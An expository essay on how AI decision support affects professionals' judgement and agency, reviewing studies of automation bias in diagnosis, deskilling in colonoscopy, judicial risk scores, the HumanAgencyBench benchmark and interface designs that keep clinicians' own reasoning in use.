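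Two kinds of behavioural test do not rely on the professional's own impressions. In a seeded-error test, researchers plant mistakes in the AI's output and see whether professionals catch them. The facts of the case stay the same while the output changes, so the test can show whether the software determined the conclusion. In a withdrawal test, researchers remove the AI and measure how well professionals work without it, preferably compared with how well they worked before they had it. A physician could pass either test and fail the other. She might catch planted errors because she reads every summary with suspicion, yet have lost the habit of taking a full history herself. Or she might still work well unaided, but fail to use that skill whenever a recommendation is on the screen.

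### Scoring the assistant instead of the person

Researchers can also test the software without any professional present. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench*, a benchmark that scores AI assistants on whether their replies support the user's agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment, and chose six behaviours that they think support it.

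| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
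| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate test messages for each behaviour and rated their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the best 2,000, grouped them by similarity and took the most central message from each group, which left 500 varied tests per behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each assistant's reply by deducting points from ten. In the Encourage Learning tests, for example, an assistant loses seven points for giving the complete answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

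The 25 models tested gave low to moderate support for agency, and no developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on Avoid Value Manipulation, with 25.1 per cent against 56.2 per cent for Meta's. On Defer Important Decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on Maintain Social Boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. The most recent models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores are already out of date.

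Because a language model may not grade other models reliably, Sturgeon and colleagues compared its scores with those of 468 people who rated 900 of the replies. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the model's scores agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The model was therefore closer to the average human view than a typical rater was, but the raters agreed little with each other about what supporting agency looks like.

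A hospital could learn something from these tests, but less than the benchmark's name suggests. The messages are single requests from simulated users, and none comes from a professional who has to sign the result. Some of the tested behaviours would also irritate an expert, such as asking guiding questions when a cardiologist requests a drug's maximum dose. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and they warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

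The results for Defer Important Decisions are the most relevant to discharging a patient. The typical reply showed hesitation about deciding for the user, then recommended a course of action anyway. The chest-pain software would do the same if it printed "for clinician review" above its advice to discharge. Only a test with physicians can show whether that notice changes what they do.

### Wrong advice in physicians' diagnosis

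Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that it leads to. A clinician makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error when she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. The physician who clicked "accept" made an omission error, since nothing on the page prompted her to ask about walking. She would have made a commission error if she had read the triage nurse's note and still discharged the man because the risk score was low.

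Early medical experiments found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and it would be unusual for a product to be wrong in 30 per cent of cases after a perfect start.

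A more recent trial used advice from a real language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports on a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that ran between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then graded the physicians' reasoning.

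Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

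These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was sound. If the whole difference in the accuracy of leading diagnoses came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points.

The preprint concludes that errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias, but the design can't fully support this, because the control group received good advice and no group worked without AI. If these physicians would have scored 74 per cent alone, then good advice raised their scores and bad advice barely lowered them. If they would have scored 85 per cent alone, then good advice didn't help and bad advice lowered their scores by more than ten points. The published results fit both possibilities, but only the second involves physicians abandoning sound judgements. The researchers could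 have distinguished the two by adding a group without AI or by recording each physician's first diagnosis.

Some evidence supports the more worrying possibility. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this must surely refer to the odds, since a probability that starts above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. That would apply to the chest-pain summary, which a physician can verify only by reading the original notes.

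Researchers who plant errors in a test also have to choose an error rate, and 50% is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Frequent mistakes could make physicians suspicious enough to catch more than they would in practice. Physicians might be much less alert to a rare mistake after months of good advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, also planted errors in three of six cases. It compared interfaces, and both groups received the flawed advice, so it does not show how much harm the errors did.

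Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial comparing physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's preparatory work. An algorithm trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

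That conclusion is a little too strong. Two sets of notes can look alike because the physicians thought for themselves, or because they copied chatbot text that resembled what they would have written. A comparison of averages would also miss a physician who adopted one serious error in two hundred consultations. Still, the trial tested for wholesale deference under ordinary working conditions and found none. The studies suggest that wrong advice can mislead even trained physicians, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

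### What remains when the AI is switched off

The best-known withdrawal study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Software can highlight suspicious areas on the live video. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, several randomised trials and meta-analyses have consistently found that the software raises the detection rate while it is running.

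Budzyń and colleagues (2025) conducted an observational study at several Polish centres of how doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after becoming used to it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of standard colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be considerably smaller or larger than the one measured.

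The obvious worry is confounding, where something other than AI exposure changed at the same time and caused the fall. The mix of patients may have changed, for example. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma detected, and men had 1.78 times the odds of women, so a modest change in who was examined could have moved the rate. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that AI exposure multiplied the odds of detection by 0.69. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 0.73, so differences in age and sex do not explain the decline.

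They could not adjust for everything. Once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it are selected in some way, and they may differ from other patients in ways that the records do not capture. The doctors on duty, the time of day and the time pressure may also have changed. Random assignment would have dealt with these problems, but the centres introduced AI for everybody, so no comparable group of doctors continued without it.

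Even if AI exposure did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt, rather than because they had lost a skill. In that case, they might have recovered within a week of working without one. The researchers suggest only "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Showing deskilling, meaning the loss of an ability or the failure to acquire it, would require evidence that the decline persists when doctors know they are working without AI and try their best. The distinction makes little difference to patients on the day the software fails, but it determines the hospital's remedy, because a lapse of attention may need only a reminder, while a lost skill needs retraining.

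*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, however, regards that study's data as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither an improvement nor a decline in skill. The Polish result therefore gives hospitals good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is not yet enough to support the belief that AI generally makes doctors worse.

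A more decisive study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. A year may not be long enough, since some skills may fade over several years. None of this research measures whether the doctors' judgements were their own. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas than she used to is still the author of every examination she performs without the software, but she may have lost some of the competence that makes her authorship valuable to patients.

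### Judges and risk scores

Courts that introduced risk scores have not seen the large changes in who goes to prison that would be expected if judges behaved like the physicians in the diagnostic trials. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research, most of it from the United States, on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. They conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

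This doesn't show that judges resist bad advice better than physicians do, because the tools are different. Most of the risk scores are simple statistical formulas that weigh a few facts, such as age and criminal history, and don't produce fluent explanations as a language model does. The review also leaves out tools that draft or summarise legal documents, whose influence a judge might find harder to notice.

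Self-reliance counts only cases in which the judge was right and the advice wrong, so a high rate of overriding does not show high self-reliance either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why a judge who overrules a score might be right or wrong. She can see things that the formula does not use, such as a defendant's remorse, and some of these help her predict what he will do. She may also respond to his demeanour or her own fatigue, which are mostly noise. An observer cannot tell from the decision alone which of these led her to overrule the score.

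The scores are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments in which a standard measure of predictive accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one defendant who later misses a hearing and one who attends, an instrument gives the higher score to the one who misses it 64 to 73 percent of the time. Always following such a tool would lead a judge to make many avoidable mistakes, and departing from it at random might do the same.

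Working out whether the professional or the tool was right is harder in court than in an emergency department. If a judge releases a defendant against the tool's advice, researchers can observe whether he returns to court, but if she detains him against its advice, they can only estimate whether he would have returned. A single outcome proves little, because a defendant with a 20 per cent risk of absconding may abscond even if the score was accurate. Judges also have purposes besides prediction, such as deterrence, so a judge may depart from a risk score in sentencing without disagreeing about the risk.

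Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. Courts could collect some of this evidence with little extra work by having judges record a provisional decision and a reason before they see the risk score. These records would show how often the score changed a judge's decision and whether judges kept their original reasons. They would not show what detained defendants would have done if released.

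## Should professionals keep the decision when AI alone is more accurate?

Today's risk scores predict too poorly for judges to follow them in every case. In some other fields, AI systems now do better than the professionals they assist, which raises the strongest objection to treating agency and authorship as design goals. If a professional's involvement makes decisions less accurate, the people she serves lose health or liberty so that she can keep her agency.

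Suppose a hospital tests software on 1,000 patients with chest pain. The software alone makes the right decision for 92 per cent of them, and physicians using the software do so for 88 per cent. Involving physicians therefore raises the number of errors from 80 to 120. A patient affected by one of the 40 additional errors is unlikely to be consoled that a physician made the decision.

The figure of 40 is a net increase in errors. The physicians might have overruled the software 80 times, correcting 20 of its errors and replacing 60 of its right decisions with wrong ones. If the 20 were missed heart attacks and the 60 were unnecessary nights in hospital, the physicians' involvement would be worthwhile to anyone who thinks a missed heart attack is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary night. But the hospital cannot assume that its errors follow this pattern. *Artificial stupidity or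 logimorphism?* (2026) warns against double standards, since software, like people, can be useful without being infallible. It recommends comparing software alone, people alone and people aided by software.

### What the comparisons find

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. It grew to 0.54 when the AI was stronger than the person. When the person was stronger, the combination did better than either alone, beating the person by 0.46.

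Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was equally accurate in both. People working alone were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at classifying birds. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

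*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores, but the model alone scored far higher than either group. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) repeats that trial's figures and those of a similar study on managing patients.

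A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before and after seeing answers from CORA, an assistant that cites its sources. The table compares these results. The last figure for AI alone was calculated from the published counts.

| Task | What counted as correct | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
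|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | The right label | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying images of birds | The right label | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosing six written cases | Points on a scoring guide | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing five written cases | Points on a guide written by experts | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Dermatology exam questions | The exam's single best answer | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

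The dermatology result is very close to the invented hospital's. Across 736 answers, the physicians were right 521 times alone and 608 times with CORA, while CORA alone was right 644 times. Physicians using CORA therefore made 36 more errors than CORA alone, or 49 per 1,000 answers. Misleading citations accounted for part of the difference. In 23 cases, the physician's first answer was right, CORA's was wrong, and a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. The physician abandoned the right answer in 15 of them.

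Exam questions have an agreed answer and contain all the information needed to reach it, but a patient's history often does not. The questions also came from published collections that may have been in the model's training data. A version of CORA built on Llama 4 scored 62.2 per cent on a harder format, open-ended questions about newer case reports, but no physicians took that test for comparison.

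Other recent evidence is consistent with this. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed two studies covering six clinical settings and 8,723 case judgements. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial of two ways for clinicians to work with AI on diagnosis. Both outperformed conventional resources, but the trial did not show that collaboration was better than AI alone. The trial's report, *From Tool to Teammate*, suggests that poor collaboration may be a key limit on the use of AI in diagnosis.

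Some researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (2026) argues that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone because AI is good at recognising patterns and clinicians are good at judging the whole patient in context. Liu and others' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that this does happen, but less often than expected.

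The pooled evidence on language models is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy comparably, and their combined estimate was compatible with anything from a severe drop in accuracy to a very large gain.

### How close the tests come to practice

The most realistic comparison used records from a Boston emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, the text available when each patient arrived, when a physician first saw them and when they were admitted. The model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses for the same cases. Two other attending physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

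The published version of the study covers 76 patients. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, o1 identified the diagnosis on arrival in 67 per cent of cases, and the two physicians did so in 55 and 50 per cent. Newer models may well do better, so the accuracy objection will probably get stronger.

However, nobody in that comparison was treating the patients. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are more about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than about naming the disease. A physician can misdiagnose a man's chest pain and still be right to keep him in hospital. In a separate set of virtual cases, the researchers counted how many diagnoses that were too dangerous to miss appeared on each list of possible diagnoses. The model did not significantly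 outperform physicians on this measure.

"AI alone" is also a slightly misleading label for software that reads notes people have written. If the triage nurse had not recorded that the pain came back on walking, a model reading the record could not have used it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) partly removed this dependence by testing a system that gathers information itself. In 150 synthetic consultations in Polish, the system's main diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82 per cent of cases, against 57 per cent for eight physicians. It also scored higher on the choice of tests and initial treatment. But because the patients were synthetic, the study left out what a physician could learn from seeing that a patient looks grey or from pressing on their ribs.

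### Why a better system can make a worse team

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that if a professional combined her evidence perfectly with the AI's, the team would be at least as accurate as either alone. It would be more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contained all of hers.

People don't combine evidence perfectly. If a physician and the software rely on the same nurse's note, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions, and a physician who overlooks the overlap becomes too confident. In the paper's model, whether the team, the unaided person or the AI alone is most accurate depends on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

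Carelessness can have a similar effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

The accuracy lost by involving a person can therefore change. In a simulation, a rule that adjusted how much the person trusted the AI recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was strong. A gain of that size would remove 26 of the invented hospital's 40 extra errors.

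The hospital could also look at why its physicians overruled the software. Suppose 25 of the 80 overrulings rested on a relevant fact the software did not have, such as pain on walking. These corrected 15 errors and introduced 10. The other 55 rested on general unease, and they corrected 5 errors and introduced 50. If the hospital allowed only the first kind, total errors would fall to 75, fewer than the software makes alone.

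Research on American judges gives this idea some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Angelova and others examined 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little. Extra information seems to help only people who can tell which parts matter, so the hospital would have to test its rule before relying on it.

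### What is professional agency for?

If some cost in accuracy remains after such improvements, whether to pay it depends on why professional agency matters at all.

One answer is that a professional's discretion matters only as a means. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) defends this position for medicine. Patients may decide as they like about their own lives, even against rational reasons, but physicians have discretion only to promote patients' health and well-being while respecting their autonomy. The essay calls this "purposeful autonomy". If another method served that purpose better, limiting physicians' discretion would be justified.

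The essay argues that physicians still need discretion over whether to follow AI tools, because the tools have limits and general rules cannot cover every patient. To exercise it, they need enough information about the tool, the competence to use its output and the freedom to depart from it for good reason. They are not entitled to ignore a tool that helps them serve their patients better, but they may reject a recommendation when they have arguments that it is wrong for a particular patient. In the invented hospital, physicians who used that permission freely did more harm than good, so anyone who holds this view should care a great deal about which arguments justify a rejection.

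A second answer is that agency matters for the professional's dignity and the meaning of her work. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 computer-based tasks. Workers tended to associate the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. The researchers want AI designed to protect meaningful work. On this view, a physician who spent her career confirming a machine's conclusions would lose something valuable even if every patient did well.

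The third answer is that professionals owe it to the person affected to keep the decision. A patient or defendant is entitled to deal with a human who has considered their case and can answer for the outcome. Coeckelbergh's argument that people may demand reasons for decisions made with AI leads naturally to this position.

The three answers differ over who may hand the decision to the software. If human agency is only a means to good decisions, the decision should go to whoever makes it best, and nobody's permission matters much. If agency protects the professional's dignity, she can give it up. If it is owed to the patient, he can waive it, and he wrongs nobody if he is told the figures and prefers the software's 92 per cent accuracy.

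### A measurement, a sentence and a ventilator

Suppose software measures the width of the aorta, the body's main artery, on a scan more accurately than radiologists do. Someone who values agency as a means will delegate the measurement. Someone who thinks agency is owed to the patient can agree, because the patient needs a physician who can answer for acting on the result but doesn't need her to take the measurement. Only the appeal to dignity gives a reason to refuse. A radiologist may take real pride in measuring well, but her pride doesn't justify a greater risk of missing a patient's dangerously wide aorta.

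Sentencing is harder. Algorithms have produced impressive results in simulations of bail decisions, where some American judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or be rearrested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report one simulation by Kleinberg and others in which following an algorithm could cut either crime, mainly missed court hearings, by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. But in the first field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, giving judges a risk score made no significant difference to their error rates.

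A criminal sentence has no comparable measure of success. Researchers usually count rearrests or new convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on how heavily police patrol an area. Somebody must also decide how many people it is acceptable to jail unnecessarily to prevent one crime, and data cannot determine that number.

Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would leave out what the defendant deserves for what he has already done. Someone who values judges' agency as a means to good outcomes could count just punishment as one of those outcomes. But people disagree about what punishment is just, so nobody could then calculate that the software was right 92 per cent of the time. The judge's job satisfaction is no reason to send anyone to prison, but the defendant also has a claim to hear why he is losing his liberty from a court that considered him.

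Finally, suppose a woman is unconscious on a ventilator and has left no instructions. Software predicts from her records what she would choose, and its makers say it is right more often than relatives or physicians. Researchers could test this claim by asking healthy people in advance what they would choose, but the same people may want something different after three weeks in intensive care. The software's accuracy would also be irrelevant if the woman had wanted her daughter to decide, even at the risk of a mistake. The decision never belonged to the physician, whose professional agency consists mainly in explaining the situation honestly and helping the daughter speak for her mother.

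AI can help with that explanation. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written for end-of-life scenarios in intensive care. An estimated 85.4 per cent of ratings for AI drafts revised by physicians were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6 per cent for physicians' own texts and 53.3 per cent for unrevised AI texts. The study took place at one centre and used invented scenarios, but its results fit a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people and AI worked together better on creating things than on choosing between options.

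The appeal to dignity cannot justify making clients bear extra errors in any of these cases, but it is a good reason to prefer the more fulfilling of two arrangements that serve clients equally well. The other two answers work best together. Whoever gets the best outcomes should measure the artery, but a machine with a better forecast would still not be entitled to pass sentence, because of what people are owed.

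### Which decisions to reserve

A decision is reserved when a professional must make it based on her own assessment, using AI at most as an aid. The cases suggest four questions to ask before delegating a decision.

Contested values are the clearest reason to leave a decision with a professional. Competent people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much risk justifies a night in hospital. Software that makes this decision has to apply some threshold. A person should choose that threshold openly, and the patient's wishes should be able to change it.

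Another reason for professionals to keep the decision is weak ground truth, meaning that nobody can reliably find out afterwards which answer was right. The accuracy objection depends on a trustworthy accuracy figure. Independent measurements can provide one for assessments of an artery, but rearrest records can't show whether a sentence was just. When a vendor claims 92 per cent accuracy, the hospital should ask what counted as correct and who judged it.

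Reasons matter most when a decision takes something from a person or overrides their wishes. While the patient with the scan wants an accurate number, the defendant needs to be able to dispute the grounds for his sentence, and someone has to have considered those grounds.

A decision is a good candidate for delegation with later review if someone can notice and undo any errors. An irreversible decision, such as removing a ventilator, calls for a chance to object beforehand. But irreversibility alone does not favour a human decider, since a patient facing permanent harm has even more reason to want whichever decider makes fewer mistakes.

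In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) propose matching the AI's role to a task's risk and complexity. The AI gets autonomy over simple, low-risk tasks, while high-risk tasks require strict human oversight, even simple ones such as dispensing medication. They argue that people may catch rare but very serious errors even when the AI is better on average. The weakness in this scheme is that high stakes justify oversight only if it reduces dangerous errors, which a pharmacy would need to check. If its staff introduce more of these errors than they catch, the high stakes are a reason to remove them from that step.

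Discharging the man with chest pain involves several decisions. The software can estimate his risk if its estimates are better than the physicians'. The department should set the acceptable risk, because that is a question of values. The physician should decide whether this man goes home, because she can find out what the record lacks, he may want reasons, and a mistake could kill him before anyone can reverse it. But she should need a specific reason to overrule the estimate, because overrides based on unexplained unease had such poor results in the invented figures.

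### Would delegating routine work leave more agency?

A defender of delegation can reply that professionals would gain agency by giving up more decisions. A physician who no longer measures arteries or copies blood results could spend the time talking to patients. On this view, her influence over the decisions that need her is what matters, and counting the decisions she makes would be a poor way to measure it.

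Ranjit and colleagues' survey partly supports this. Workers associated the tasks least exposed to AI with relationships, emotional awareness and meeting people in person, which are much of what a frightened patient needs. But the tasks most exposed to AI were often ones that gave workers a sense of agency, so delegating them would take away some of that agency as well as drudgery, and could lead to deskilling.

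The time savings are uncertain too. Wang and colleagues combined three studies of clinicians using language models and found no overall difference in the time they took. But in a narrower task, screening patients for cancer trials, a randomised study by Guido and others found that people working with AI matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time. The reply is about this sort of work, which has written criteria and an answer that somebody can check.

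The reply also assumes that someone can tell in advance which cases are routine. The man with chest pain would have been classed as routine, because his first tests were normal and his estimated risk was 1.5 per cent. A hospital that uses software to sort its patients therefore needs physicians to examine a random sample of the patients classed as routine before reading the software's summary.

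## Which interfaces leave the professional's own judgement in use?

A physician can have the authority to decide whether a man with chest pain goes home and still have little left to decide, because her screen shows a recommendation and a finished note before she has met him. She might think more for herself if the software presented its output later, in another form, or for only part of the task. But each of these changes would take more time, require more effort, or lead her to ignore some good advice.

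### Her own view first, or help on request

An interface can build the researchers' two-judgement method into ordinary work by having the physician enter "discharge", "admit" or "repeat the blood test", with a reason, before she sees the software's recommendation. This avoids the extra deference that people seem to show when the advice comes first. It also makes any disagreement obvious, so she cannot change her answer to match the software's without noticing.

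Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed in *To Trust or to Think* that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI. Their study predates today's language models, which produce much more fluent arguments, so it gives a reason to try cognitive forcing with current systems but doesn't show how well it would work. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza note in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* that these techniques may temporarily increase mental workload. If entering a view and a reason takes a minute per patient, a physician who sees 30 patients in a shift loses half an hour.

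Committing to a view can also make people stubborn. The invented physician who disagreed with the software about 50 of 200 patients gave up nine correct judgements and 24 mistaken ones, a net gain of 15. Suppose the hospital makes her write out her full reasons before she sees the advice, and that doing so makes her less willing to change her mind. She then gives up only five correct judgements, but also only 18 mistaken ones. Her self-reliance rises from 55 to 75 per cent, but her net gain falls to 13, so two more patients get the wrong decision. Whether that is acceptable depends on which patients are affected.

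The interface can also show advice only when the physician asks for it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, recommend this for writing tools because unrequested suggestions can interrupt people and make them feel managed. They acknowledge that users may then miss helpful suggestions or forget that help is available. The problem is worse in diagnosis, because a physician who feels sure that the man has pulled a muscle most needs a second opinion but has no reason to ask for one.

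Letting a professional choose whether to consult an AI does not protect her from bad advice either. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and those given flawed advice still did worse.

Some professionals need help during a conversation, as a social worker might while interviewing a mother. In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) had 18 people with interviewing experience each conduct three simulated research interviews over video. In one interview they had no AI, in another they could request a few keywords suggesting what to explore, and in another the software offered complete follow-up questions unprompted. An interviewer given keywords still has to work out the question, instead of being able to read one off the screen.

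The interviewers valued the help, but their preferences varied with the situation, and they resisted the AI when it seemed to assess or compete with them. The two AI versions differed in both timing and detail, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of asking for help from the effect of receiving only keywords. The study examined experience and did not measure which version produced better interviews.

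### A verdict or competing arguments

Most decision support gives one recommendation, often with an explanation, a format Fregosi and colleagues call "oracular". Buijsman and colleagues report that, in tests, popular explanation techniques did little or nothing to help people reject wrong outputs and accept right ones.

Miller's "evaluative AI" would help the physician test hypotheses instead of giving her a recommendation. She names the possibilities she is considering, and the software sets out the evidence for and against each. For the man with chest pain, the normal electrocardiogram and first blood test count against a heart attack, while the pain when he walks counts in favour of a heart problem. She still has to decide how much each fact matters. This takes longer than reading a recommendation, and she loses the benefit of the recommendation in cases where it would have been right.

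Fregosi and colleagues have turned a similar idea into what they call judicial protocols, in which a clinician decides between two diagnoses. In the "alternative" version, one system presents both diagnoses and justifies each. In the "antagonist" version, two systems each argue for a different one. Both versions are meant to get the clinician to look for a fact that distinguishes the diagnoses, which for this man would mean asking what brings the pain on.

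In their experiment, medical students and clinicians from the University of Milan each diagnose ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first five come with a single simulated recommendation and an explanation, and the other five with one of the judicial protocols. The researchers record accuracy, confidence and how useful participants find the system. Data collection was still under way when they described the study, so they had no results to report. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that practice could account for any improvement, since everyone sees the single recommendations first.

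Participants also complete a new 22-item questionnaire on whether they felt steered by the system, whether the decisions felt like their own and whether they accept responsibility for them. In one item, they agree or disagree that they would have reached essentially the same decisions without the system. People judge their own agency unreliably, so the answers will show how the protocols feel to use but not how they affect clinicians' judgement.

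The protocols can also draw physicians' attention away from a third diagnosis, such as a blood clot in the lung, by presenting only two. When the software's best single answer is usually right, an equally persuasive case for the other diagnosis may lead physicians to reject good advice. Because a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion, the quality of the two arguments may be a poor guide to which diagnosis is correct. Competing arguments seem most useful when the software has no clear best answer, or when the disagreement is about values, which no accuracy figure could settle.

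### A completed analysis or one built step by step

Professions often have frameworks that list what a good analysis should cover, and software can build these frameworks into its interface. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this in an experiment with 800 adults from the online platform Prolific. The study did not specifically recruit professional negotiators, and around half of the participants had no negotiation experience.

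Participants had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation, using 15 documents totalling nearly 7,000 words. They represented an invented aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp, and had to negotiate with the militia member who controlled access. The framework, which came from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators, covers the interests behind each side's stated position, the points they agree on and the terms the organisation cannot concede. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions.

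| Version | What participants had besides the documents | Participants | Used the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | A notepad | 181 | Not available |
| Chat | A notepad and a chat assistant | 260 | 81.9% |
| Completed analysis | A chat assistant and a framework that AI had already filled in | 206 | 62.6% |
| Step-by-step analysis | A chat assistant and an empty framework, which AI filled in from the conversation | 153 | 90.8% |

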